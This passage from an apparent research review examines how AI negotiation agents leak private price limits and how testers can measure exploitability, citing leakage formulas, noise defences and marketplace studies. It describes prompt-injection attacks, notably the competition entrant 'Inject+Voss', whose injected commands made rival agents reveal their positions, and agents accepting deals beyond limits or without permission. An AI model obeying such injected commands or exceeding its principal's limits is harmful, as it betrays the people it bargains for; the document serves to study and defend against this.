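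Prompting a language model to be more guarded can reduce deals as well as disclosures. Li and Shi wrote seven loyalty rules that tell the agent to treat the other side as an "adversarial stranger". When Liu gave these rules to Qwen3.5-9B, the share of episodes with a disclosure fell from 54% to 35%, but the deal rate also fell from 59% to 26% and the average surplus from 0.13 to 0.04. Li and Shi argue that the trade-off is structural because none of the prompts and training methods they tried achieved low rates of both leaking and refusing. However, the trade-off may not hold for other methods. In Liu's simulator, a rule-based "careful" agent disclosed nothing, reached a deal in 82% of scenarios and achieved an average surplus of 0.70. Its task was easier than a language model's because it writes no free text and Liu designed it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were generated.

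### What pressure added

Liu ran every situation seven times, once with a cooperative counterparty and once with a counterparty using each of six tactics. The table gives the change from the cooperative version in percentage points, averaged over the 17 models. "Any breach" includes disclosures, deals beyond the limit and steps taken without the principal's permission. "Faithful success" means the agent reached the right outcome without a breach.

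| Tactic | Any breach | Limit stated | Faithful success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh opening offer, slow concessions | +6 | +3 | −7 |
| Stonewalling | +3 | +3 | −9 |
| Fishing for a private fact or the limit | +4 | +1 | −3 |
| False deadline | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hidden instructions in a message | +16 | +3 | −12 |
| Invented law or policy | 0 | −2 | +1 |

The last four tactics use the same pricing rule as the cooperative counterparty, so their effects come only from their wording. Hidden instructions did by far the most damage, but mostly by getting the agent to reveal identity details or accept without permission. No tactic changed how often agents stated their limit by more than 3 points. Even fishing raised it by only 1 point, though in some of those episodes the counterparty asked for another private fact instead. Most agents that revealed their limit would apparently have done so unprompted,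 so a tester can find this weakness with a polite counterparty.

### Working out a limit nobody stated

An agent that never mentions its limit can reveal it through its offers. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of Alice, whose agent is bargaining over a health insurance premium with a private budget of $3,000. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The first step is 250 and the second is 100, or 0.4 times as large. If each later step is also 0.4 times the one before, the offers approach

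2,600 + 250 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 3,017.

The insurer used three offers and basic algebra to estimate Alice's budget to within $17. Encrypting the budget would not have prevented this, because the insurer did not need to see it.

To measure this, a tester can build a guesser, a program that reads the conversation and names the limit, and see how much the conversation improves its guesses. Researchers in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, have a standard measure, which *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) credits in its original form to a 2009 paper by Smith. Before the conversation, the best guess is the most common limit. If P(x) is the probability of limit x, that guess is right with probability

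V_before = max over x of P(x).

After seeing behaviour y, the best guess is whichever limit is now most likely. Averaged over everything the guesser might see, it is right with probability

V_after = sum over y of max over x of P(x) × P(y given x).

Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio,

leakage = log₂(V_after ÷ V_before),

measured in bits. Each bit doubles the guesser's chance of being right.

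Suppose a buyer's limit is equally likely to be 70, 80, 90 or 100, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. If the buyer opens at 50 when its limit is 70 or 80 and at 65 when it is 90 or 100, a guesser who has seen the opening is right half the time. The opening leaks log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = 1 bit. If the buyer opened at 70% of its limit, the guesser would always be right and the leakage would be 2 bits.

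These formulas assume an ideal guesser who knows how every kind of buyer behaves. A trained guesser does worse, so its success is a lower bound on the leakage. Similarly, a search for an exploiter gives a lower bound on what a perfect exploiter would gain.

### Guessing from offers, with and without noise

Rani generated 3,000 artificial negotiations in which an agent with a private budget between $2,000 and $8,000 raises its offers according to a formula. Three standard machine-learning programs then estimated the budget from the record of each negotiation. An estimate counted as correct if it was within $300. Always guessing the middle of the range would be correct about 10% of the time.

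The proposed defence adds random noise to each offer, with the most in the first round and the least in the last. A final step stops any offer from going over the budget.

| Guesser | Correct without noise | Leakage | Correct with noise | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 81.7% | 3.0 bits | 38.5% | 1.9 bits |
| Random forest | 83.3% | 3.1 bits | 40.2% | 2.0 bits |
| Neural network | 83.0% | 3.1 bits | 32.5% | 1.7 bits |

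(The bits come from dividing each figure by the default of 10%, so 83% gives log₂ 8.3 ≈ 3.1 and 38.5% gives log₂ 3.85 ≈ 1.9. Because near misses count as correct, this is a close relative of min-entropy leakage and not exactly the same quantity.)

Rani describes the improvement as a 43–50% reduction in the guessers' accuracy, but these figures are percentage points. The noise removed between a third and a little under half of the leakage, measured in bits. The guessers were still right three to four times as often as the default.

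The defence also had drawbacks that the headline results obscure. Negotiations took about 43% longer, and the success rate fell from 97% to 90.4%. Rani reports that the agent's "Nash surplus" rose slightly, from 0.890 to 0.908, but defines this as the final price divided by the agent's private limit. For a buyer like Alice, a higher ratio means a worse deal. A buyer with a limit of 100 would have paid 89 without the defence, 90.80 with it, and 95.40 at the highest noise level tested.

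### How much the noise really hides

Rani trained the three guessers on offers without noise and then tested them on offers with noise. This fairly represents the situation when an agent first uses a new defence. Later, anyone trying to guess the agent's limit can collect noisy offers and train on those.

Rani also tested one guesser that adapts to the noise, a neural network that uses "meta-learning". It was right 34.1% of the time instead of 32.5%, but the paper gives almost no details of how it adapted. The 1.6-point gain is within sampling error if the test set was the fifth of the data set aside for evaluation, about 600 negotiations. More importantly, the random forest had already reached 40.2% without adapting, so the adaptive test did not use the strongest available guesser. A random forest retrained on noisy offers would have been a harder check.

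The last round can also reveal the limit. The concession formula makes the agent's final offer equal to its limit, and the noise schedule shrinks to zero in the same round, so anyone who sees that offer knows the limit exactly. To prevent this, Rani kept some noise in the experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.05. But the step that keeps offers within the budget undoes much of the benefit. Half the time the noise is positive and the program cuts the offer back to the limit, and the rest of the time the offer falls slightly short. If the noise is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the guesses, a guesser who took the last offer as the limit would be within the tolerance about 84% of the time. The reported accuracies are much lower, perhaps because many negotiations ended before the last round.

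The guessers in this study only read the record of a negotiation, but a real seller could keep the negotiation from ending early by rejecting the first two offers and waiting for the third. Rani acknowledges that the study does not cover active opponents.

The defence has a formal guarantee, differential privacy, which caps how much more likely any set of offers can be under one private limit than under a neighbouring one. The guarantee doesn't cover these experiments, as Rani notes, because the proof assumes that the program cuts offers back to a public ceiling rather than to the private limit. Even if it did, the cap would be loose, because the paper's formula and settings allow a ratio of e²⁰, or about 485 million, in the last round alone.

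The data also contains no language, so no buyer writes "I really can't go above 75". The offers come from one formula, which makes them easy to interpret without noise. A language model's offers may follow a less regular pattern, but its messages give the guesser more evidence. Liu's benchmark, by contrast, checks what an agent writes but does not measure what its concessions reveal.

### What a known limit costs

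To measure how much surplus an agent loses because the other side learned a private fact, Liu added one sentence to the careful agent's messages stating its private limit, and changed nothing else in its strategy. The agent's average surplus fell from 0.70 to 0.00, and the share of scenarios that ended in a deal fell from 82% to 60%.

The zero follows from how Liu programmed the counterparty. Normally, each concession closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its current offer and the most it would give. Once it detects a disclosed limit, it offers exactly that amount and concedes nothing further. Any deal after that gains the principal nothing, so by disclosing the limit, the agent loses whatever it would otherwise have kept. The result is useful as a worst case, but it doesn't show that real counterparties would behave this way.

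Liu tested a similar change with two language models, adding a sentence that stated the agent's limit to the end of its first message. Only the counterparty saw this sentence. Among the pairs of runs where both versions ended in a deal and the agent hadn't disclosed its limit unprompted, the surplus fell by 0.30 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.32 for Qwen3.5-4B. The drops were smaller over all pairs, at 0.21 and 0.12, partly because some agents had already disclosed their limits.

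Language-model counterparties make much less use of what they know. In the Edinburgh study of grocery bargaining, the side that didn't know the other's limit took more of the surplus with every model tested. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from Salesforce. Two copies of Qwen3-235B bargained over ten terms of a car deal, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice to use them as leverage and to offer just enough to be accepted. In the table, 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal outcome. Each row covers 100 bargains.

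| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller was informed, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the information helped the seller. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of Qwen, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

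The informed agents had understood the information, since in their private reasoning they usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the bargain. Sellers then moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting much in return. The final price depended far more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. One reason may be that the general instructions told every agent that making a deal was important and to seriously consider offers that seemed reasonable.

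This evidence about leaked limits is indirect, because the lists ranked preferences and did not include the walk-away point. A seller who knows a buyer's limit only has to ask for that amount, which takes less planning than trading ten terms against one another. Liu's counterparty does this in a few lines of code. Disclosure may therefore do an agent little harm against today's general-purpose models but a great deal against a seller designed to exploit it.

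### How far leakage can stand in for exploitability

A low leak rate gives a buyer some protection, because a seller who knows the buyer's limit can take the whole surplus without risking the deal. A seller who doesn't know the limit has to choose between asking for too little and losing deals by asking for too much. Leakage is also easier to test than exploitability, because a guesser learns from labelled examples and never has to bargain.

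Leakage can also bound how much a counterparty gains by learning about the limit. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) describes a general version of leakage that uses the guesser's expected gain from the best available action instead of its chance of being right. For a seller, the action is setting a price and the gain is the profit. According to a result stated in *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016), the largest ratio of expected gain after an observation to expected gain before it, across all measures of gain and all starting distributions, equals the largest ratio for plain guessing. So if observing an agent's behaviour can at most double anyone's chance of guessing its limit, it can at most double a seller's expected profit.

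The amount an agent leaks may still not match the money it loses, and a leak can even help the agent. Suppose a seller with a cost of 60 will name one final price. There is an 80% chance that the buyer's limit is 100, and otherwise it is 90. Three-quarters of buyers with a limit of 100 open warmly, as do a third of those with a limit of 90. The chance that the limit is 100 is therefore 90% after a warm opening and 60% after a cool one. The seller's best guess is 100 either way, and it is right 80% of the time whether or not the seller sees the opening, so the min-entropy leakage is zero.

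The seller nevertheless profits from the opening. Without it, the seller always asks for 100 and earns 0.8 × 40 = 32 on average. With it, the seller does better to ask for 90 after a cool opening, because 30 for certain beats 0.6 × 40 = 24. A third of openings are cool, so the average rises to

2/3 × 0.9 × 40 + 1/3 × 30 = 34.

The buyer gains too. A fifth of buyers have a limit of 100 and open coolly, and they now pay 90 instead of 100, so the buyer's average payoff rises from 0 to 2. Some of the buyers with a limit of 90 also get a deal where there was none before. In this example the price of disclosure is negative. (The ceiling holds here. If the two limits were equally likely, the opening would raise the guesser's success from 50% to 71%, a factor of 1.42, while the seller's profit rose by a factor of 1.06.)

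An agent has to reveal some private information to bargain usefully. If it leaked nothing, it would behave the same way whatever its limit was. A buyer whose limit could be anywhere from 70 to 100, and who never accepts a loss, could then never pay more than 70. It would miss every deal with a seller whose cost was 80, even when its own limit was 100. In the supply-chain game of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the equilibrium players agree quickly because the seller's offers and the buyer's replies reveal what the buyer knows about demand. Penalising all leakage would therefore train agents to miss deals that benefit both sides.

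An agent can also lose money without leaking its limit. Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma-4-26B each stated their limit in 2% of Liu's episodes, the lowest rate of the 17 models. Gemma averaged a surplus of 0.32, but Qwen averaged −0.34 because it accepted deals beyond its limit in 26% of episodes. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports a milder version of this in a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, which tried to accept offers that would have lost it money even though it knew its own value or cost.

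Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between stating the limit and average surplus, calculated from Liu's published table, is about −0.5. Without Qwen3.5-0.8B, it is −0.75. Models that leaked more tended to earn less, but most of them were also weaker in other ways, and Liu's counterparty exploits every leak it detects. The correlation would probably be weaker against a counterparty that detected fewer leaks.

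Many exploits don't require knowing the agent's private limit. For example, a buyer that raises its offer whenever somebody mentions a rival bidder would pass a leakage test.

### A guesser paired with a seller who acts on the guess

A better test would measure the leak and its cost in the same bargains. We propose the following design, which combines Rani's guessers with Liu's controlled comparisons.

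1. State how likely each limit is. Then run the agent on limits drawn from that distribution, with all its defences switched on.
2. Train a guesser on those conversations to give a probability for each possible limit. Train it once on the offers alone and once on the offers and messages together, to find out how much the words reveal.
3. Give three sellers the same pricing rule, which is to ask for whatever earns the most on average given their beliefs. The first seller knows only the starting probabilities, the second also has the guesser's, and the third knows the true limit.
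4. Run all three on new bargains with the same limits, and report the guesser's success, the deals closed and what each side earned.

Suppose the seller's cost is 60, and the buyer's limit is 80 with 60% probability and 100 otherwise. The guesser identifies either limit correctly 80% of the time, and each seller names one final price.

| Seller | Guess correct | Leakage | Deals closed | Seller earns | Buyer keeps |
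|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities only | 60% | 0 | 100% | 20 | 8 |
| With the guesser | 80% | 0.42 bits | 88% | 24 | 1.6 |
| Knows the limit | 100% | 0.74 bits | 100% | 28 | 0 |

The first seller asks for 80 every time. The second asks for 100 when the guesser favours 100, which loses some deals with buyers who could only pay 80. The buyer's gain falls from 8 against the first seller to 1.6 against the second, so the price of disclosure is 6.4. The seller gains only 4 of this, and the other 2.4 is lost in the failed deals. The guesser extracts 0.42 bits, a little over half of those available, but the buyer loses 80% of its gain. A developer who saw only the number of bits might well have considered the leak acceptable.

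The pricing rule should be a formula or a trained policy. A general-purpose language model with the guess in its prompt might act on it without profiting, which would make the leak look harmless. In the Salesforce study, informed sellers moved towards what the buyer wanted and got little in return. The tester should also let the second seller choose early offers that draw out the limit, because waiting for a revealing final offer is one of the simplest things a real seller can do. The first seller then needs the same freedom to stall and probe, and should lack only the guesser. Otherwise part of the measured difference would come from better tactics.

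The tester should also search for an exploiter in the ordinary way. If the exploiter gains much more from the agent than the seller with the guesser does, the agent has weaknesses that keeping its limit secret won't fix. If it gains about the same, the leak may be the main problem, and the developer can try filtering messages or adding noise to offers. The tester then has to train a new guesser on the changed agent, since the old one may fail simply because the behaviour is unfamiliar.

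## Tournaments, marketplaces and field pilots

An agent in an open market bargains with whoever turns up, whereas in the tests described so far a researcher chose the counterparties and often the attack. The agent's results in such a market show what those counterparties took from it. The evidence comes from one company's internal marketplace, a public competition and several simulated markets.

### An office marketplace

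Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to a real market. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees $100 each to spend on one another's belongings. Claude briefly interviewed each employee about what they would buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then wrote listings, haggled and closed deals in free text without human intervention. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

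Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time and didn't tell the employees how they differed. In the real version and one of the others, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the remaining two, each agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

This let Anthropic compare prices for the same item. A seller got $2.68 more with Opus than with Haiku, and a buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was $20.05. One broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. These price differences leave out part of the disadvantage of using Haiku, since people with Haiku also made about two fewer deals. But Anthropic notes that the differences could be too high if Opus found better opportunities instead of bargaining harder.

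The employees hardly noticed the difference between the two models' results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. So a developer can't rely on complaints to find out that an agent is losing money.

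Regret is the earlier definition closest to what Anthropic measured, because the comparison shows how much better another agent would have done for the same person in a similar market. It doesn't show how much an exploiter could gain. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially adversarial, and some agents missed easy chances to get a better price. The bike buyer's agent announced in its listing that it had up to $100 to spend, but the Opus seller asked for about $75 and settled for $65.

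### Losses nobody planned

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), sellers did take advantage of a disclosed budget. Nine language models bargained with one another over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Each buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

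With the largest budget, some buyers paid more than the retail price. In a sample of conversations the researchers read, this often began when the seller asked for the buyer's budget. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then asked for a price near that figure, and the buyer accepted. For example, a buyer with a budget of 120 might pay 115 for an item with a retail price of 100. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay in this way.

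Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Zhu and colleagues think buyers stopped bargaining once the price was within their budget. But some of the gap is unavoidable, because a buyer with a small budget needs a low price to close a deal within it.

Some agents broke their price limits. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, o3 in 2.7% and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.5%. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives a rate above 10% for GPT-3.5.) As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B accepted less than its cost in 7.9% of cases. Some of these breaches may be scoring errors, because GPT-4o read each conversation and decided whether the two sides had reached a deal and at what price.

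The researchers also measured how much a party loses by having a weaker agent than the other side. When DeepSeek-R1 played both roles, the average price was about $1.4 million, because the products included property. Replacing the buyer with GPT-3.5 raised the price by 2.1%, and replacing the seller with GPT-3.5 lowered it by 14.1%. The second figure is the fall in the seller's revenue, though the paper describes it as the seller earning 14.1% less. Profit falls by more. If the goods cost the seller 80% of the original price, the seller would lose 71% of its profit.

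GPT-3.5 was such a weak seller that the buyer's skill hardly mattered. The average discount it gave differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the most and least successful buyers. A trained exploiter might therefore show only a small gain over ordinary buyers, who already got large discounts.

### Concessions within a group

Overall results can also hide a weakness if agents bargain only with their own kind. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 216 people with two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with Bayesian agents, programs that estimate how much the other players value each item and propose the trade with the highest expected gain. Players traded coloured chips in groups of three, without conversation, and each player valued the chips differently. Each group contained only people, only copies of one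 language model or only Bayesian agents.

The Bayesian groups achieved 74% to 80% of the highest possible gains from trade, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, language models reached 62% and people 59%. GPT-4o proposed trades that gave more away, and the other players usually accepted them, while people proposed more balanced trades and were refused more often.

Suppose one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another values it at $0.90. Selling it to the second player adds $0.70 to the group's gains, whatever the price. The seller gets $0.05 of this if the price is $0.25 and $0.65 if it is $0.85. The group's total is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the seller bargained badly. Qian and colleagues warn that agents as accommodating as GPT-4o could concede too much in adversarial bargaining. Testing such agents in a mixed group would show how much of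 the surplus they lose to people or Bayesian agents.

### The entrant that attacked

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition that gave people a reason to look for exploits. Each of the 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, wrote instructions for an agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so any advantage had to come from the instructions. The agents bargained with one another about 120,000 times over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

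Inject+Voss claimed the most value of any agent. Its messages contained commands that got the other agent to reveal its bargaining position and the offers it might make. Whenever the other agent then made a worse offer than those it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "how am I supposed to do that?", a question that the negotiation writer Chris Voss recommends for applying gentle pressure. Its designer worked for a company that sells AI negotiation services.

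The other agents hadn't been built to resist such commands, or at least not well enough, so the result shows a weakness that many of them shared. The designer wrote one set of instructions for the whole field, so the result doesn't measure the most that any one agent could lose. An attacker targeting a single known agent could try hundreds of wordings on it.

Toughness alone had mixed results. Agents with friendlier instructions reached more deals but got less from each one, while more dominant agents got more from the deals they closed. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices or chances of selling. Inject+Voss had an advantage because it used a specific method of extracting information, which a general instruction to be tough doesn't provide.

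The competition's best all-round agent planned its strategy in detail before bargaining and had safeguards to keep counterparties from reading its plan. It closed 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of the agents. This suggests that an agent can protect its secrets and still make deals, though the planning may have contributed more to these results than the safeguards did.

### A ranking that depends on the field

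Vaccaro and colleagues used resampling to check how many negotiations they needed to identify a reliable winner. With 100 to 200 negotiations per agent, the same agent typically won at least 95% of the simulated competitions. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain a win among these entrants, but new entrants could still change the result. If most of the other agents had blocked injected commands, for example, Inject+Voss would have had to rely on its question alone.

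In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied which programs took part in a simulated freight market. Nine kinds of program acted as carriers and nine acted as shippers. Each carrier bargained with every shipper at once by exchanging prices, without free text. A matching procedure then paired carriers with shippers and could discard an agreed deal if the shipper had found a cheaper one. In some rounds they removed two carriers, and in others two shippers.

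The table gives the average margin of three carriers, in dollars above the route's reference price. A carrier that ended up with no shipper scored zero.

| Carrier | Equal numbers | Fewer carriers | Fewer shippers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the offers of a strong program | 98.5 | 111.9 | 65.1 |
| Learned by reinforcement, one opponent at a time | 90.4 | 142.0 | 40.8 |
| Calculates the best offer from a formula | 79.8 | 78.7 | 75.4 |

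A different carrier had the highest average in each market, although the three carriers were statistically tied when there were as many carriers as shippers. The second carrier, which had never faced rivals in training, found a shipper 84% of the time when carriers were scarce but only 16% of the time when shippers were scarce, because it kept losing shippers to other carriers.

The researchers, who work for a freight technology company, also tested nine open-weight language models. Each model competed for customers with three of the programs on its own side of the market and bargained with four fixed programs on the other side. "Matched" is how often a participant got a deal, and a shipper's profit is the sale price minus freight and the cost of the goods.

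| Participant | Carrier: matched | Carrier: margin | Shipper: matched | Shipper: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival that copies a strong program | 100% | 68.6 | 99% | 1,118 |
| Rival that optimises its offers | 100% | 63.9 | 100% | 1,149 |
| Rival that follows simple rules | 100% | −60.9 | 100% | 1,163 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 25.4 | 97% | 1,264 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | −20.9 | 100% | 909 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 3% | −0.4 | 3% | 4 |
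| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | −113.0 | 100% | 549 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | −136.0 | 60% | 407 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 97% | −87.6 | 100% | 585 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | −18.1 | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80% | −63.6 | 97% | 463 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 90% | −64.6 | 95% | 380 |

Against the first two rivals, the language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest profit of any shipper, but its lead was within the margin of error. As a carrier, Qwen2.5 7B conceded nearly as much as the rules allowed. It averaged $136 below the reference price, and the limit on an average route was about $143 below. Its counterparties used general-purpose strategies and had no special knowledge of Qwen.

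DeepSeek-R1 70B ran too slowly on the researchers' computer and missed the 90-second time limit on almost every move. As a carrier, it still counts as having beaten the simple rival, because its score near zero was better than the rival's average loss of $60.90. This is another case of an agent scoring well by not trading. All nine models are well behind today's best, and each was tested with only one prompt, so the margins are weak evidence of what current agents would earn.

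### A good record and the worst case

Market data can show that exploitation is happening, which counterparties benefit and roughly how much they take. It can't show the worst case, because a skilled exploiter may be rare or may not have arrived yet. Poker tournaments had the same limitation, since programs that did well in them could still lose heavily to a best response.

The buyer described earlier keeps 22 against ordinary sellers and 5.4 against an exploiter. If 1% of the sellers it meets are exploiters, its average falls by only 0.17, to 21.83. If its earnings per bargain have a standard deviation of 12, the margin of error would shrink to 0.17 only after about 20,000 bargains, so the developer would probably see nothing wrong. If sellers learned of the weakness and half of them became exploiters, the buyer's average would drop to 13.7.

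Grouping the results by seller would reveal the problem much sooner. After 20 bargains with the exploiter, the buyer's average would have a standard error of about 2.7, so a drop of 16.6 would be easy to detect. But an exploiter could hide by opening a new account for every bargain.

If a particular failure, such as paying above the limit, never occurs in 3,000 independent bargains, a developer can still conclude with 95% confidence that its true rate is no higher than 0.1%. This holds only for the same mix of counterparties, so a seller who knew how to cause the failure could do so every time. It also doesn't limit how much each failure costs.

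### Turning logs into opponents

Records of real bargains can improve the other tests by supplying tactics that nobody thought to include. A search over a list of tones would never have found the injected commands of Inject+Voss, and a reinforcement learner might have missed them if almost-correct commands earned nothing. A person familiar with language models thought of them without any search. Once the tactic is known, a tester could add it in four steps:

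1. Find bargains in which the agent did much worse than usual for the same goods and limits, and read what the counterparty wrote.
2. Build a counterparty that uses the suspected tactic and can respond to whatever the agent says.
3. Run it on fresh bargains with and without the tactic, keeping its pricing the same, since the worst recorded results are partly bad luck.
4. If it does work, add the counterparty to the opponent panel and use it as a starting point in the search for a stronger exploiter.

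The second step is necessary because a recorded conversation can't respond to new offers or questions. Suppose a seller mentioned a rival bidder after the buyer offered 70. A newer version of the buyer might offer 65 and ask who the bidder is, and the recording would contain no reply. The MIT-led competition avoids this problem because each entrant is a set of instructions that testers can rerun. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest reusing the instructions with other models, which would show whether a newer agent still gives in to Inject+Voss.

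Counterparties' ratings might help testers decide which bargains to read first. The agents that bargained with Inject+Voss rated the experience poorly enough to place it in the bottom 4% of the competition. But the employees in Project Deal were about as satisfied with Haiku as with Opus, so ratings may miss smaller losses.

All of this requires a log of both sides of the conversation. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues saved only the language model's moves, so their records show Llama 3.1 8B lowering its price from $2,734 to $2,605 over five turns, but not the offers it was responding to. For each bargain, a developer should also save the agent's version, its private limit, every binding offer and, where possible, the counterparty's identity.
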